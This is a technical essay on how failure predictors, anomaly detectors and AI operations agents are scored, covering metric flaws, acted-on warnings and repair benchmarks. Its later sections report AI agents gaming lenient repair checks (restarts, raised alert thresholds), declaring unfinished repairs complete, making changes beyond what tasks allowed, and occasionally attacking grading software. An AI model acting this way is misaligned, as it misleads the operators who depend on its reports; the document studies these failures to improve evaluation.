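
Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, had already found that the test data were too easy. They could solve 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark, or 86%, with one line of code each. They used the labels to search for the best settings for each series, so this figure overstates how well such code would work in practice. Even so, success on this benchmark is no evidence that a complicated model is needed. They also found wrong labels, and NASA series in which a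 single anomaly made up more than half of the test data. Under point adjustment, an anomaly that long is nearly impossible to miss.

Several other rules keep the idea that one alert can be enough without giving so much credit to luck. Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which adjusts a stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score, which combines the share of stretches detected with the precision for individual points. It also describes a version of point adjustment that requires a flag within the first few points of a stretch, which suits operations teams because a late alert is worth little. The detector that flags 5% of points at random gets these scores in the example with five stretches:

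| Rule | F1 of random flags |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.05 |
| Point adjustment | 0.68 |
| Point adjustment, flag needed in the first 10 points | 0.34 |
| PA%K, with K = 20 | 0.05 |
| Composite F-score | 0.10 |

Plain F1 can be too strict, because people often label a whole period as anomalous even when parts of it look normal. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest reporting PA%K alongside plain F1.

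### Whether the newer scores work

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Zongye Lyu, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of these replacements. It used 12 measures to score detectors with no skill, such as random noise, on 250 series from an archive that Wu and Keogh built to avoid the old flaws, and on five other benchmarks. A measure failed on a series if a no-skill detector scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors.

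With a single random run, the replacements held up well. The worst of them was affiliation-F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly, and it failed on 11% of the series. But researchers often run a method many times and report the best result. With the best of 41 no-skill runs, the failure rates on the archive were very different:

| Measure | One random run | Best of 41 runs |
|---|---|---|
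| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 98% |
| AUC | 4% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K = 20 | 1% | 7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 8% |

Affiliation-F1 was even easier to inflate than the old point-adjusted F1, which failed on about 76% of series when the best of 41 random runs was used. The AUC of random scores varies widely when a series has only one anomaly, so some of the 41 runs will score well by chance. The precision of random flags stays near the base rate, which was 0.34% in the typical series, so repeated attempts raise it very little.

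This protection is weaker on Numenta's benchmark, where anomalies are much more common. VUS-PR, a precision-recall measure that tolerates small errors about where an anomaly starts and ends, failed on a quarter of the series there with the best of 41 runs. It is the main score of TSB-AD, a large benchmark from 2024. On a set of server data, hardly any measure failed often, because the real detectors did too well for a lucky run to match. Zongye Lyu recommends precision-recall measures and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they made.

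Practice has only partly changed. *PaAno* (2026) used VUS-PR to tune its detector and 46 rivals on TSB-AD. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) rejects both point adjustment and affiliation-F1 and tests on 314 datasets. But one of the four measures it uses instead, Range-AUC-PR, did badly in Zongye Lyu's test, where the best no-skill detector and the best real one had the same median score of 0.51. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted F1, but it also reports plain F1 and PA%K and warns that the point-adjusted score can be too high.

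*Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) summarises recent comparisons that correct for the scoring flaws, in which simple methods consistently beat elaborate ones. A company that chose a complicated detector because of its point-adjusted F1 may well have bought the worse product.

### Predicting how much life is left

Some models predict a component's remaining useful life, for example that an engine will last another 80 flights. These predictions are usually scored by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. RMSE treats a prediction 20 flights too long the same as one 20 flights too short. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, explains that this is unsuitable because overestimating an engine's life can cause a failure in flight, while underestimating it only wastes part of the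 engine's life.

NASA's scoring function penalises overestimates more than underestimates. Overestimating an engine's remaining life by $x$ flights adds $e^{x/10} - 1$ to the score, and underestimating it by $x$ flights adds $e^{x/13} - 1$. The score is the total over all engines, and lower is better. A prediction that is 20 flights too long adds 6.4, and one that is 20 flights too short adds 3.7. At 50 flights, the penalties are 147 and 46.

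Papers usually express both cases as the predicted life minus the true life, and the sign is easy to get wrong. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) prints the correct formula but describes late predictions as underestimates of the remaining life, when they are overestimates. A score programmed from that description would favor late predictions, which are the dangerous errors.

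Because the penalty grows exponentially, one bad prediction can decide the result. Suppose model A overestimates the life of each of 100 engines by 20 flights, while model B is exactly right about 99 and overestimates the last by 100. B has half the RMSE of A (10 against 20), but its NASA score is 22,025 against A's 639. Ranking A above B may be right for aircraft, since B's one error could cause a crash, but it is probably wrong for disks with backup copies.

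The score is also a sum, so a smaller test set tends to give a lower total. *Causal Inference based Transfer Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only on the same test set, and that studies using NASA's newer engine data don't share one. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026), which uses NASA's older set of simulated engines, reports the RMSE, average absolute error and average signed error alongside the NASA score. The signed error shows whether a model tends to predict too long a life.

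Another measure, alpha-accuracy, is the share of predictions that fall within a set percentage, often 20%, of the true remaining life. It becomes stricter as failure approaches, allowing an error of 20 flights when 100 remain but only two when 10 remain. However, it treats overestimates and underestimates the same.

Teams that predict the life of disks or servers should not copy NASA's formula unchanged, because its constants, 10 and 13, only make sense for a particular unit of time. If a model overestimates a disk's life by five days, the penalty is 0.65 when the team measures in days and about 163,000 when it measures in hours. Teams would do better to base the penalties on what an early replacement and an unexpected failure cost them.

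## Scoring a predictor whose warnings are acted on

Companies buy failure predictors in order to act on their warnings, which makes precision harder to calculate than if they only watched what happened after each warning. When a cloud provider gets a warning about a server, it usually drains the server, moving customers' work elsewhere and sending it no new work. An empty server can't fail while serving customers, so a correct warning and a false alarm leave the same record. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, call such cases "uncertain positives".

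Suppose a provider's predictor flags 1,000 machines and the provider drains them all. Another 200 machines fail without a warning. If nobody had acted, 300 of the flagged machines would have failed, but the provider can't know that. Its scores depend on how it counts the drained machines:

| Drained machines count as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Failures averted | 100% | 83% |
| False alarms, since none failed | 0% | 0% |
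| What they really were | 30% | 60% |

Both conventions are wrong, and a provider can use whichever is more flattering. The team that runs the predictor can claim 1,000 averted failures when it asks for a bigger budget, and the provider can count only the 200 machines that actually failed when it advertises its hardware's reliability.

Some operators test the drained machines instead, which is how ByteDance's engineers arrived at the 80% precision that Sun and colleagues report. Testing is much better than assuming the answer, but finding a fault doesn't prove that a failure was averted, because the defective part might have kept working for another year. Tests can also miss intermittent faults.

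### What the model learns from its own warnings

Operators regularly retrain predictors on recent records, so the choice of convention also affects the next model. Recording drained machines as failures trains the new model to treat the old model's false alarms as correct, while recording the machines as healthy trains it to ignore signs of failure. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes the second mistake in medicine. A risk score prompts doctors to treat people with high blood pressure, fewer of them fall ill, and a score retrained on the results underestimates the danger of high blood pressure.

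Li and colleagues measured the damage from the first mistake. They divided server records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, into five periods and retrained four kinds of neural network after each one. The average F1 fell from 78% in the second period to 57% in the fifth. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because hardware and workloads change. But models retrained with the true labels, which came from a separate test environment, still scored 72% in the fifth period, so the wrong labels seem to account for about 15 of the 21 points lost.

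Leaving the drained machines out of the training data gave only 66%. A predictor flags most of the failures it is good at recognising, so dropping the flagged machines removes the most useful examples. Only 19% of the failures in the Backblaze disk records remained. Li and colleagues got 70% by including each drained machine twice, once as a failure and once as a healthy machine, with weights based on how often warnings are right. They estimated that precision from before anyone had acted on the model's warnings, so the estimate may go out of date.

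Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this problem. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Here, a model with parameters $\theta$ leads to its own distribution of data, $D(\theta)$, and retraining works like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

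where $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a case $Z$. Each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model led to, but once the new model is in use, the data change again.

Retraining may never settle on a stable model. Suppose a model predicts that machines with a certain worn part will fail. The operator drains them and records no failures, so the retrained model predicts that such machines are safe. The operator then leaves them alone and they fail, so the next model predicts failure again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They also prove that retraining settles if the error function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. A fixed threshold for draining makes the second condition harder to meet, because a tiny change in a machine's score can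 decide whether it stays in service.

A model that no longer changes when retrained isn't necessarily good. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work, compares such stable models to echo chambers, because the data they give rise to never contradict them. For example, a predictor might flag every server with a particular harmless temperature reading. If the provider drains those servers and records them as failures, retraining will produce the same useless rule every time, with a recorded precision of 100%.

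### Leaving some warnings alone

The provider can correct for this by leaving a random share of the flagged machines in service. If it leaves 100 of the 1,000 in service and 30 fail, precision is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 39%. Because the choice was random, roughly the same share of the other 900 would have failed. Draining them therefore averted about 270 failures (190 to 350, given the interval), but it also moved work off about 630 machines that would not have failed. The provider can also estimate recall, because it can see the 200 failures that came without a warning. Estimated recall is 300/500, or 60%.

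The figure of 270 is correct only if draining always works. If 18 of the 900 drained machines (2%) fail before the provider has moved the work away, the true benefit is 252 failures avoided (28% of 900). The provider should therefore record the same outcome for both groups.

This knowledge costs the provider up to 30 failures that it could have prevented. Leaving 400 machines alone would narrow the interval to 30% plus or minus 4.5 points, but about 120 of them would fail. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues study the same trade-off for a medical risk score, where doctors treat a holdout group without seeing the score and researchers use that group to train the next version. The total cost is

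$$\text{cost}(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $n$ is the number in the holdout, $k_1$ is the average cost per person without a score, and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost with a score trained on $n$ people. A larger holdout leaves more people without a score but makes the score better for everyone else. Under their assumptions, the holdout only needs to grow with the square root of the population. A fleet 100 times larger would need a holdout ten times larger, so the share of machines at risk would fall by 90%.

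The holdout also provides better training data. Each of the 100 machines represents ten flagged ones, so the provider can leave the drained machines out of the training set and give each held-out machine a weight of ten. The next model then learns from records that are noisy but not biased.

The warnings to ignore have to be chosen at random. If engineers choose them, they will probably pick warnings about the machines that look healthiest, and the failure rate among those machines will understate the predictor's precision. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise warn against using patients who received a score but no treatment as a substitute for a holdout.

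### When doing nothing is too dangerous

A holdout is reasonable when a failure means a few customers' servers restart, but much harder to defend when the machine runs a hospital's records system. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout can itself be unethical, because an inaccurate score harms everyone it is used on. But they accept that in some settings nobody may go without the score, and its users must then put up with a worse one.

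Alternatively, the provider could compare two actions. It could drain half of the flagged machines immediately, and stop sending new work to the other half but wait a day before draining them. Failures in the second group during that day show how many warnings were both right and urgent. The comparison measures only the difference between the actions, so if both groups do equally well, it doesn't show whether either action was necessary.

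Another option is a staggered rollout, in which the provider starts acting on warnings at a few randomly chosen data centres and adds the others over several months. The sites still waiting serve as a control group, and every site is eventually protected. But machines at one site often fail for shared reasons, such as a cooling problem, so a provider with only six sites will get an imprecise estimate even if it has thousands of machines.

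The provider can also leave warnings unacted on only for low-stakes machines, such as those that run internal tests. Or it can move customers' work away as usual, then run the empty machine under an artificial load for a week before repairing it. This takes only some capacity out of use, but a machine that keeps running under the artificial load might still have failed under the real one.

*Deoxys* (2024) describes a system that chooses an action by applying causal inference to past records instead of running live experiments. The paper criticises live experiments because they need a learning period and can make service worse during it. Using past records is safer for customers, but it gives the right answer only if the records include everything that influenced the engineers' earlier choices. If engineers drained machines that made unusual noises and nobody recorded that reason, no statistical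 method can fully correct for it.

### Microsoft's Narya

The best-documented experiment on acted-on warnings is Narya, a system Microsoft began running in Azure in June 2019. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Narya predicted server failures caused by hardware faults, using 51 hand-written rules and a machine-learning model that looked seven days ahead. Azure had previously responded to every warning by blocking new virtual machines (VMs, the computers that customers rent) from the server and trying to move the existing ones without interrupting them. After seven days, it forced off any that remained and sent the server for repair.

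Narya instead assigned flagged servers to different actions at random. Some experiments included a group for which Narya did nothing. A server flagged twice in the same experiment got the same action both times, because its two conditions were probably related. Narya counted interruptions from the moment of the decision, not from the start of the action, because otherwise interruptions would have been counted over a shorter period for slow actions. The experiments that reached a clear result took a median of 29.5 days, and the longest took 140.

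Microsoft later added a bandit algorithm, which uses the action that seems best on more servers but keeps testing the others. In January 2020, doing nothing in response to one warning about slow disk operations seemed slightly better than moving the VMs. By late March, moving them was consistently better, and the engineers didn't know why. If they had stopped testing in February, they might have kept the worse action.

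Levy and colleagues judged each action mainly by the annual interruption rate:

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\text{VM interruptions}}{\text{total VM lifetime in days}} \times 365 \times 100$$

The interruption rate is the number of interruptions per 100 VMs per year. If 1,000 VMs run for 30 days and have five interruptions, the rate is 6.1. It can be calculated without deciding which warnings were right, and it includes interruptions caused by moving VMs needlessly.

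Precision alone would have been a poor guide to how much acting on a warning helped. In past records, 85% of the servers with a certain disk controller error failed within seven days. But when Narya began moving VMs off such servers in July 2019, customers at first had hardly fewer interruptions than in the group where it did nothing. Many of the servers failed before their VMs could be moved, or had disks already too damaged to move them. By December, customers had about 28% fewer interruptions than in that group, mostly because Narya had kept new VMs off the servers.

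Acting on warnings can even make service worse. *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures* (2024) includes the interruptions from "cold" migrations, in which a VM has to stop before it moves. If $y$ is the share of VMs that need one, its formula can be rearranged as

$$\text{reduction in interruptions} = \text{recall} \times \left(1 - \frac{y}{\text{precision}}\right)$$

The reduction is negative if precision is below $y$. Suppose the provider drains all 1,000 flagged machines, each with one VM, and 40% of the VMs need a cold migration. That causes 400 interruptions, and the 200 missed failures bring the total to 600. Without the predictor there would have been 500, so the predictor increased interruptions by 20%. But if the provider counts every drained machine as an averted failure, it will believe it cut interruptions from 1,200 to 600.

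In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by an estimated 26% compared with the old policy. Always choosing the best of the tested actions would have reduced them by 35%. Both percentages cover only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targeted. The old policy also acted on warnings, so the 26% measures the value of choosing better actions, not of predicting failures.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence, but the estimate can still be wrong. In July 2020, after a firmware change, one rule began flagging many healthy servers. The old policy would have disrupted those servers, so Narya's worse predictions made its estimated savings jump. Levy and colleagues noticed this and published a corrected figure alongside the original. Rare events can also distort the results for small groups. In April 2020, one server in a group on which Narya took no action had 106 VM interruptions.

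### Clusters that train AI models

Microsoft has since built a broader system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, which became operational in 2024 and covers AI workloads. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that it has reduced reboots by a further 36% or more. It still uses randomised tests, along with a newer bandit algorithm that takes each server's circumstances into account. The announcement doesn't explain how Microsoft measured the 36% or give a separate figure for AI workloads. When Azure can't move a VM itself, it asks the customer to redeploy it before a deadline. Redeploying can also interrupt the customer's work, so a fair measure should count those interruptions.

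Evidence from clusters dedicated to training AI models is thinner. Thousands of GPUs may work on one training job, and Sun and colleagues note that a single unhealthy one can hold up the rest, so ignoring a correct warning can delay the whole job. They ran their system in production at ByteDance for a month without a randomly chosen group of ignored alerts for comparison, so we can't tell how many failures it averted. ByteDance also retrains the model on the latest 100 days of data and uses the last 20 of those days to decide whether the new version is precise enough. Engineers act on alerts during those days, so the labels probably depend partly on what earlier versions flagged.

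A holdout, in which some alerts are deliberately ignored, would have been a slow way to measure the predictor's precision at ByteDance. Ignoring 10% of the month's 50 alerts would have left five machines to observe. If four of them had failed, the 95% confidence interval for precision would have run from 28% to over 99%. At five ignored alerts a month, ByteDance would need 20 months to collect 100.

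Smaller clusters provide even less data. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) had only ten identified GPU failures to analyse from about two months of monitoring a 504-GPU cluster. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the server exclusions from training runs, so the result of a randomised test could depend mostly on which group those three were assigned to.

Operators could reduce the training time lost in a holdout by saving the job's progress more often while a flagged machine stays in use, so that a failure would lose minutes of work instead of hours. The machine would have to stay in use for a day or two, because ByteDance's correct warnings typically came 17 to 36 hours before the failure. Several operators could also collect enough cases much sooner by agreeing on the same rules and pooling their results.

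## Checking that an automated repair is real

An operations agent can clear an alert and report success while customers still can't use the service. Its repair rate and repair time therefore depend on the repair check, which decides whether a repair counts as successful. In *Incident-Arena*, a test of ten AI models, dropping half of the repair check would have raised the success rate from 38% to 71%.

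### From injected fault to verdict

Researchers test operations agents by breaking a working system on purpose, because they then know exactly what is wrong with it. SREGym, the benchmark that Clark and colleagues published in May 2026, contains 90 such problems. In one, the test software starts a small social network with simulated users, then gives the user account service the wrong network port. The agent can read measurements, logs and records of individual requests, and run commands that change the system. It first submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair and submits again to say it has finished. The second submission triggers a program, written for that problem, that checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

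How the fault is created also matters. Some benchmarks use chaos-engineering tools, which imitate symptoms, for example by dropping network packets. Clark and colleagues object that these faults can only be fixed by stopping the tool, which shows nothing about repairing a real defect. They count six such scenarios among the 36 in ITBench, an older benchmark. SREGym plants real defects, such as wrong settings, buggy code and failing disk reads.

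### Four repair checks

The main benchmarks use different criteria for a successful repair. According to *Incident-Arena*, ITBench counts a repair as successful when the alert clears, and AIOpsLab does so when every service is running afterwards. SREGym requires the fault to be gone and the system to be healthy.

*Incident-Arena*, from October 2026, uses a two-part check, the strictest of the four. The outcome check continues simulated user traffic for three minutes after the agent stops, and requires speed, error rate and the amount of work completed to stay within limits. The safety check restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also tests whether the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact.

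The choice of check matters a lot in the online shop's outage, where a limit of 20 database connections instead of 200 made one checkout in five fail while every server kept running. The table shows the likely result of each check for seven responses, assuming the simplest version of each check.

| What the agent does | Alert cleared | Services up | Fault gone, system healthy | Good under load, lasting, in scope |
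|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Raises the alert's threshold | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Restarts the checkout software every four minutes | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Diverts traffic to the other data centre | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Corrects the limit in the running software but not in the saved settings | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Corrects the limit everywhere and deletes the waiting orders | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
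| Corrects the limit everywhere | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The restarts keep the alert from going off because it needs five minutes of failures to trigger. Doing nothing passes the second check because the servers never stopped. *Incident-Arena* guards against this kind of mistake by requiring, for every task, that a reference repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

The result of a service-quality test also depends on traffic. The shop's wrong setting was harmless until the evening, so an agent that did nothing at noon would pass any test run before the shoppers arrived.

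The diversion the shop's engineer made at 18:40 ended the outage for customers, but it fails the two stricter checks because the wrong setting is still in place. A company that reports time to mitigate should accept the diversion, while one that reports time to resolve should not.

### Passing by restarting everything

Clark and colleagues report that a script that keeps restarting components can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because the restarts clear the alert without removing the defect. They take the figure from *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the agent Stratus. Eight of its ten authors also worked on ITBench, so they had little reason to exaggerate the benchmark's weakness. Since 8 of 18 is 44%, an agent with that score may have done no more than restart components.

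On AIOpsLab and ITBench, Stratus repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. That comparison is still informative because the earlier agents faced the same lenient checks. But the success rates probably overstate how often each agent removed the fault.

An agent also needs a repair check of its own, to decide whether to keep a change. Stratus records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands, and then calculates how severe the remaining trouble is:

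$$\text{severity} = w_1 \times \text{alerts} + w_2 \times \text{service agreements broken} + w_3 \times \text{unhealthy machines}$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive. If severity has risen, Stratus undoes the changes and tries something else. This rollback makes it much safer to let an agent experiment, and Clark and colleagues credit it for Stratus's high repair rate in their own tests.

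However, the formula has the same weakness as the alerts. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the shop's outage has set off one alert and broken one service agreement, so severity is 2. Raising the alert's threshold lowers severity to 1, and the rule requires keeping that change. The guarantee that severity never rises above its starting level also applies only between attempts. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 30, which customers would notice in the minutes before Stratus restores the old state.

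### Repairs after a wrong diagnosis

Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every SREGym problem. These are the results without added disturbances:

| Agent and model | Diagnosis correct | Repair succeeded | Both | Repair rate when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 54% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 62% |
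| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 22% |

Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of the problems but both correctly diagnosed and repaired only 54.8%, so about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. The share for Claude Code was about 20%.

Some of these agents recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. Others noticed that the problem persisted and tried again. Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

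A repair of this kind isn't necessarily a fluke. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers often restore service without knowing the cause, by moving work off a faulty machine or reverting the latest change. Flukes are more likely when the repair check is weak, because an agent that keeps guessing will eventually pass it by accident. SREGym makes this less likely by testing for the planted fault itself. A correct diagnosis still helps, and it raised the repair rate by between 28 and 46 percentage points in these runs.

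In a second set of runs, the test software added two brief, unrelated disturbances every five minutes. Every agent diagnosed fewer problems correctly because they tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Claude Code's repair rate barely changed, but the rate for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

Of the 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 are variations on similar failures, and 13 involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack. The agents did much worse on those 13:

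| Diagnosed and repaired | Older problems | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

In one new problem, a disk intermittently fails to read data. Stratus and Claude Code attributed the fault to the application's error handling in all their runs, and neither ran a disk test. Another new problem involves a metastable failure, in which a system stays broken after the trigger has gone. Requests in a hotel-booking application time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. A short burst of extra processor load makes requests time out, and the retries then create enough traffic to keep the system overloaded. A repair check for such a failure has to run for a while, because the system may recover briefly and collapse again.

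The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Thirteen problems with three runs each give only 39 runs per agent, and Claude Code's successes rose from 11 to 19 when the test software added disturbances. There is no obvious reason why disturbances should help, so much of that difference is probably chance. Claude Code's drop came entirely from its diagnoses, since it repaired 74.4% of the new failures, slightly more than the 71.6% for the older problems.

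### Repairs that do not last

*Incident-Arena* has only 20 tasks, but its researchers ran 3,000 trials on them, testing each of the ten models three times per task at every available level of reasoning effort. Thirteen tasks use a chat system modelled on Slack, six use business software and one uses an online shop. The agent has an hour. The paper's table of outcome and safety verdicts gives these totals:

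| | Safety check passed | Safety check failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check passed | 1,139 | 990 |
| Outcome check failed | 246 | 625 |

Almost half of the 2,129 trials that ended with good service failed the safety check. A benchmark that measured only service quality would have counted all 2,129 as repairs. The gap was widest on a task with two faults, one of them in a database connection pool. All 150 trials of that task ended with good service, but only 15 passed both checks.

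A separate table sorts the failures by cause. One trial can appear in several rows:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| A planted fault or the damage it had done was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 |
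| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

The table of causes covers 1,948 failures, but the table of verdicts implies 1,861. The lower figure is probably right, because the ten models' success rates also add up to 1,139 passes. The counts by cause are therefore best read as rough proportions.

Partial repairs were common. Twelve tasks contain more than one fault, and in 595 trials of these tasks the agent made only some of the necessary changes. Only 15 of those 595 trials passed, but the agent declared the work complete in 549.

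Some of the failures may be unfair to the agents. The checks are hidden and the instructions deliberately brief, so an agent could break a rule about permitted changes without knowing it existed. In 57 failures, the agent changed the right setting but went past the allowed limit. A real company would presumably tell its agent about such limits, or enforce them.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with different tasks. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, such as repairing a storage cluster or restoring a database. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. The last figure comes from only two tasks, so it is weak evidence about cleanup in general.

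These percentages are much higher than the 38% in *Incident-Arena*, partly because they count single checks, whereas an *Incident-Arena* trial has to pass every check. If a repair had to pass ten independent checks, each with a 91.5% chance of success, it would pass all ten only 41% of the time. The best combination in Gao and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, averaged 89.2% with partial credit but completed only 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

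One of the tasks recreates an incident at a university computing centre. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity did not match the one in a central registry, and users could not fetch their data. Good attempts restored the service and passed 14 of 15 checks, but almost none removed the marker that showed the incident as open. The marker would not matter to users, but a company that calculates recovery time from such markers would record the outage as still ongoing.

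Agents can also do damage while still investigating. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt opened a damaged database before copying its log of recent changes. Opening the database can discard that log, which may be the only way to recover the data.

### Agents that stop too early

In *Incident-Arena*, agents usually found the right repair quickly, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every action in the reference repair in 1,638 trials, but only 966 of those (59%) passed.

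About half of the other 672 trials failed only the outcome check. In some of these, the agent declared success while a restart was still running or a backlog was still clearing. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent did not clean up. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes. In 145 trials it moved a maintenance period to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it had already repaired a connection pool but then raised the limit too far.

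Agents that declared success within two minutes of completing the repair passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. The pattern held when the researchers compared trials on the same task. They conclude that agents should test the service under load and otherwise leave a finished repair alone. The advice is sensible, but the figures don't prove it, because an agent may keep working because it sees that the service is still unhealthy.

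A single good reading can also mislead an agent. In a modified version of one task, an outside program reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. One model reported success in 11 of 17 attempts, each time after a test write to the database had succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. The outcome check rejected all 11 reports. On the normal version of the task, the same model repaired the fault and reported it correctly all 17 times, so the false reports seem to reflect overconfidence rather than an attempt to deceive.

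Partial failures make this mistake easy. At the online shop, four checkouts in five succeed even during the outage, so an agent that makes one test purchase has an 80% chance of concluding that the shop is working. Three purchases in a row succeed 51% of the time. The agent would need 14 successful purchases in a row to bring the chance of a false conclusion below 5%.

### Disagreement about reward hacking

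A repair that satisfies the check without fixing the service may be a mistake or a deliberate shortcut. To measure how often agents take shortcuts on purpose, the researchers behind *Incident-Arena* had AI models read the records of each trial and rate how suspicious the agent's behaviour was. Four judges rated the same 2,272 trials:

| Judge | Suspicious or worse | Clear exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
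| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The most lenient judge flagged suspicious agent behavior in one trial in seven, and the strictest in two in three. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 put only 51% of trials in the same category, but they largely agreed on which trials were more suspicious, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). They seem to differ mainly in how bad behavior must be before they flag it.

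The paper's comparison of reward hacking between models relies on GPT-6 Astra, which is the harshest judge and also one of the models under test. Nobody knows which judge is most accurate, because the researchers have too few human ratings to check them against. The 2,272 trials also exclude 728 that at least one judge did not score, nearly always because it refused, and those trials may have been unusual.

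A published rate of reward hacking by operations agents therefore means little unless it comes with the name of the judge and its threshold. The repair rate is more reliable because *Incident-Arena* checks repairs with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. An agent that flushes a queue, which makes the service look healthy, fails the safety check whatever its motive. Agents have occasionally attacked the grading software instead of making the repair, so designers also need to prevent agents from accessing that software.

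### What a diagnosis score is worth

Many benchmarks score only the diagnosis, which takes fewer resources and puts no running system at risk. The simplest method compares the agent's answer with a label, such as the name of the faulty service. Clark and colleagues found that this often marked correct answers as wrong because of their wording. SREGym instead uses an AI judge, which answers nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far it extends. A diagnosis passes if it gets at least seven yeses. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judge's verdict matched a human expert's 95% of the time. This agreement is much higher than for the judges of reward hacking, probably because SREGym's judge is given the correct answer.

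An agent can reach a correct answer with little evidence. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 754 failures on two test applications so that every agent could investigate identical incidents. For each failure, they listed the facts an investigator would need to establish. In one case, a service sends traffic only to programs labelled "production", but the programs it needs lack that label. A complete investigation has to find that the service has nowhere to send traffic and compare its rule with the programs' labels.

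GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis in 68% of cases on each application, but nearly half of those diagnoses (33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other) were made without gathering all the evidence. Wang and colleagues examined 100 investigations by three models that reached the correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed between explanations without the evidence to tell them apart. In the other five, it had gathered good evidence that the scoring didn't count.

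Stopping at a telling log message is often reasonable, and an experienced engineer might do the same, but it is risky when the message can have several causes. On the harder of the two applications, GPT-5 was right on 88% of the easy faults and none of the hard ones, which were slowdowns that spread from one service to many others.

Recorded incidents make comparisons fairer, but they can't show whether a repair works. Clark and colleagues also argue that using recorded incidents removes much of the skill involved, because an engineer learns a lot from how a live system responds. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is even further from live operation, since it asks models to predict repairs as text, using incident reports from services such as Azure and GitHub.

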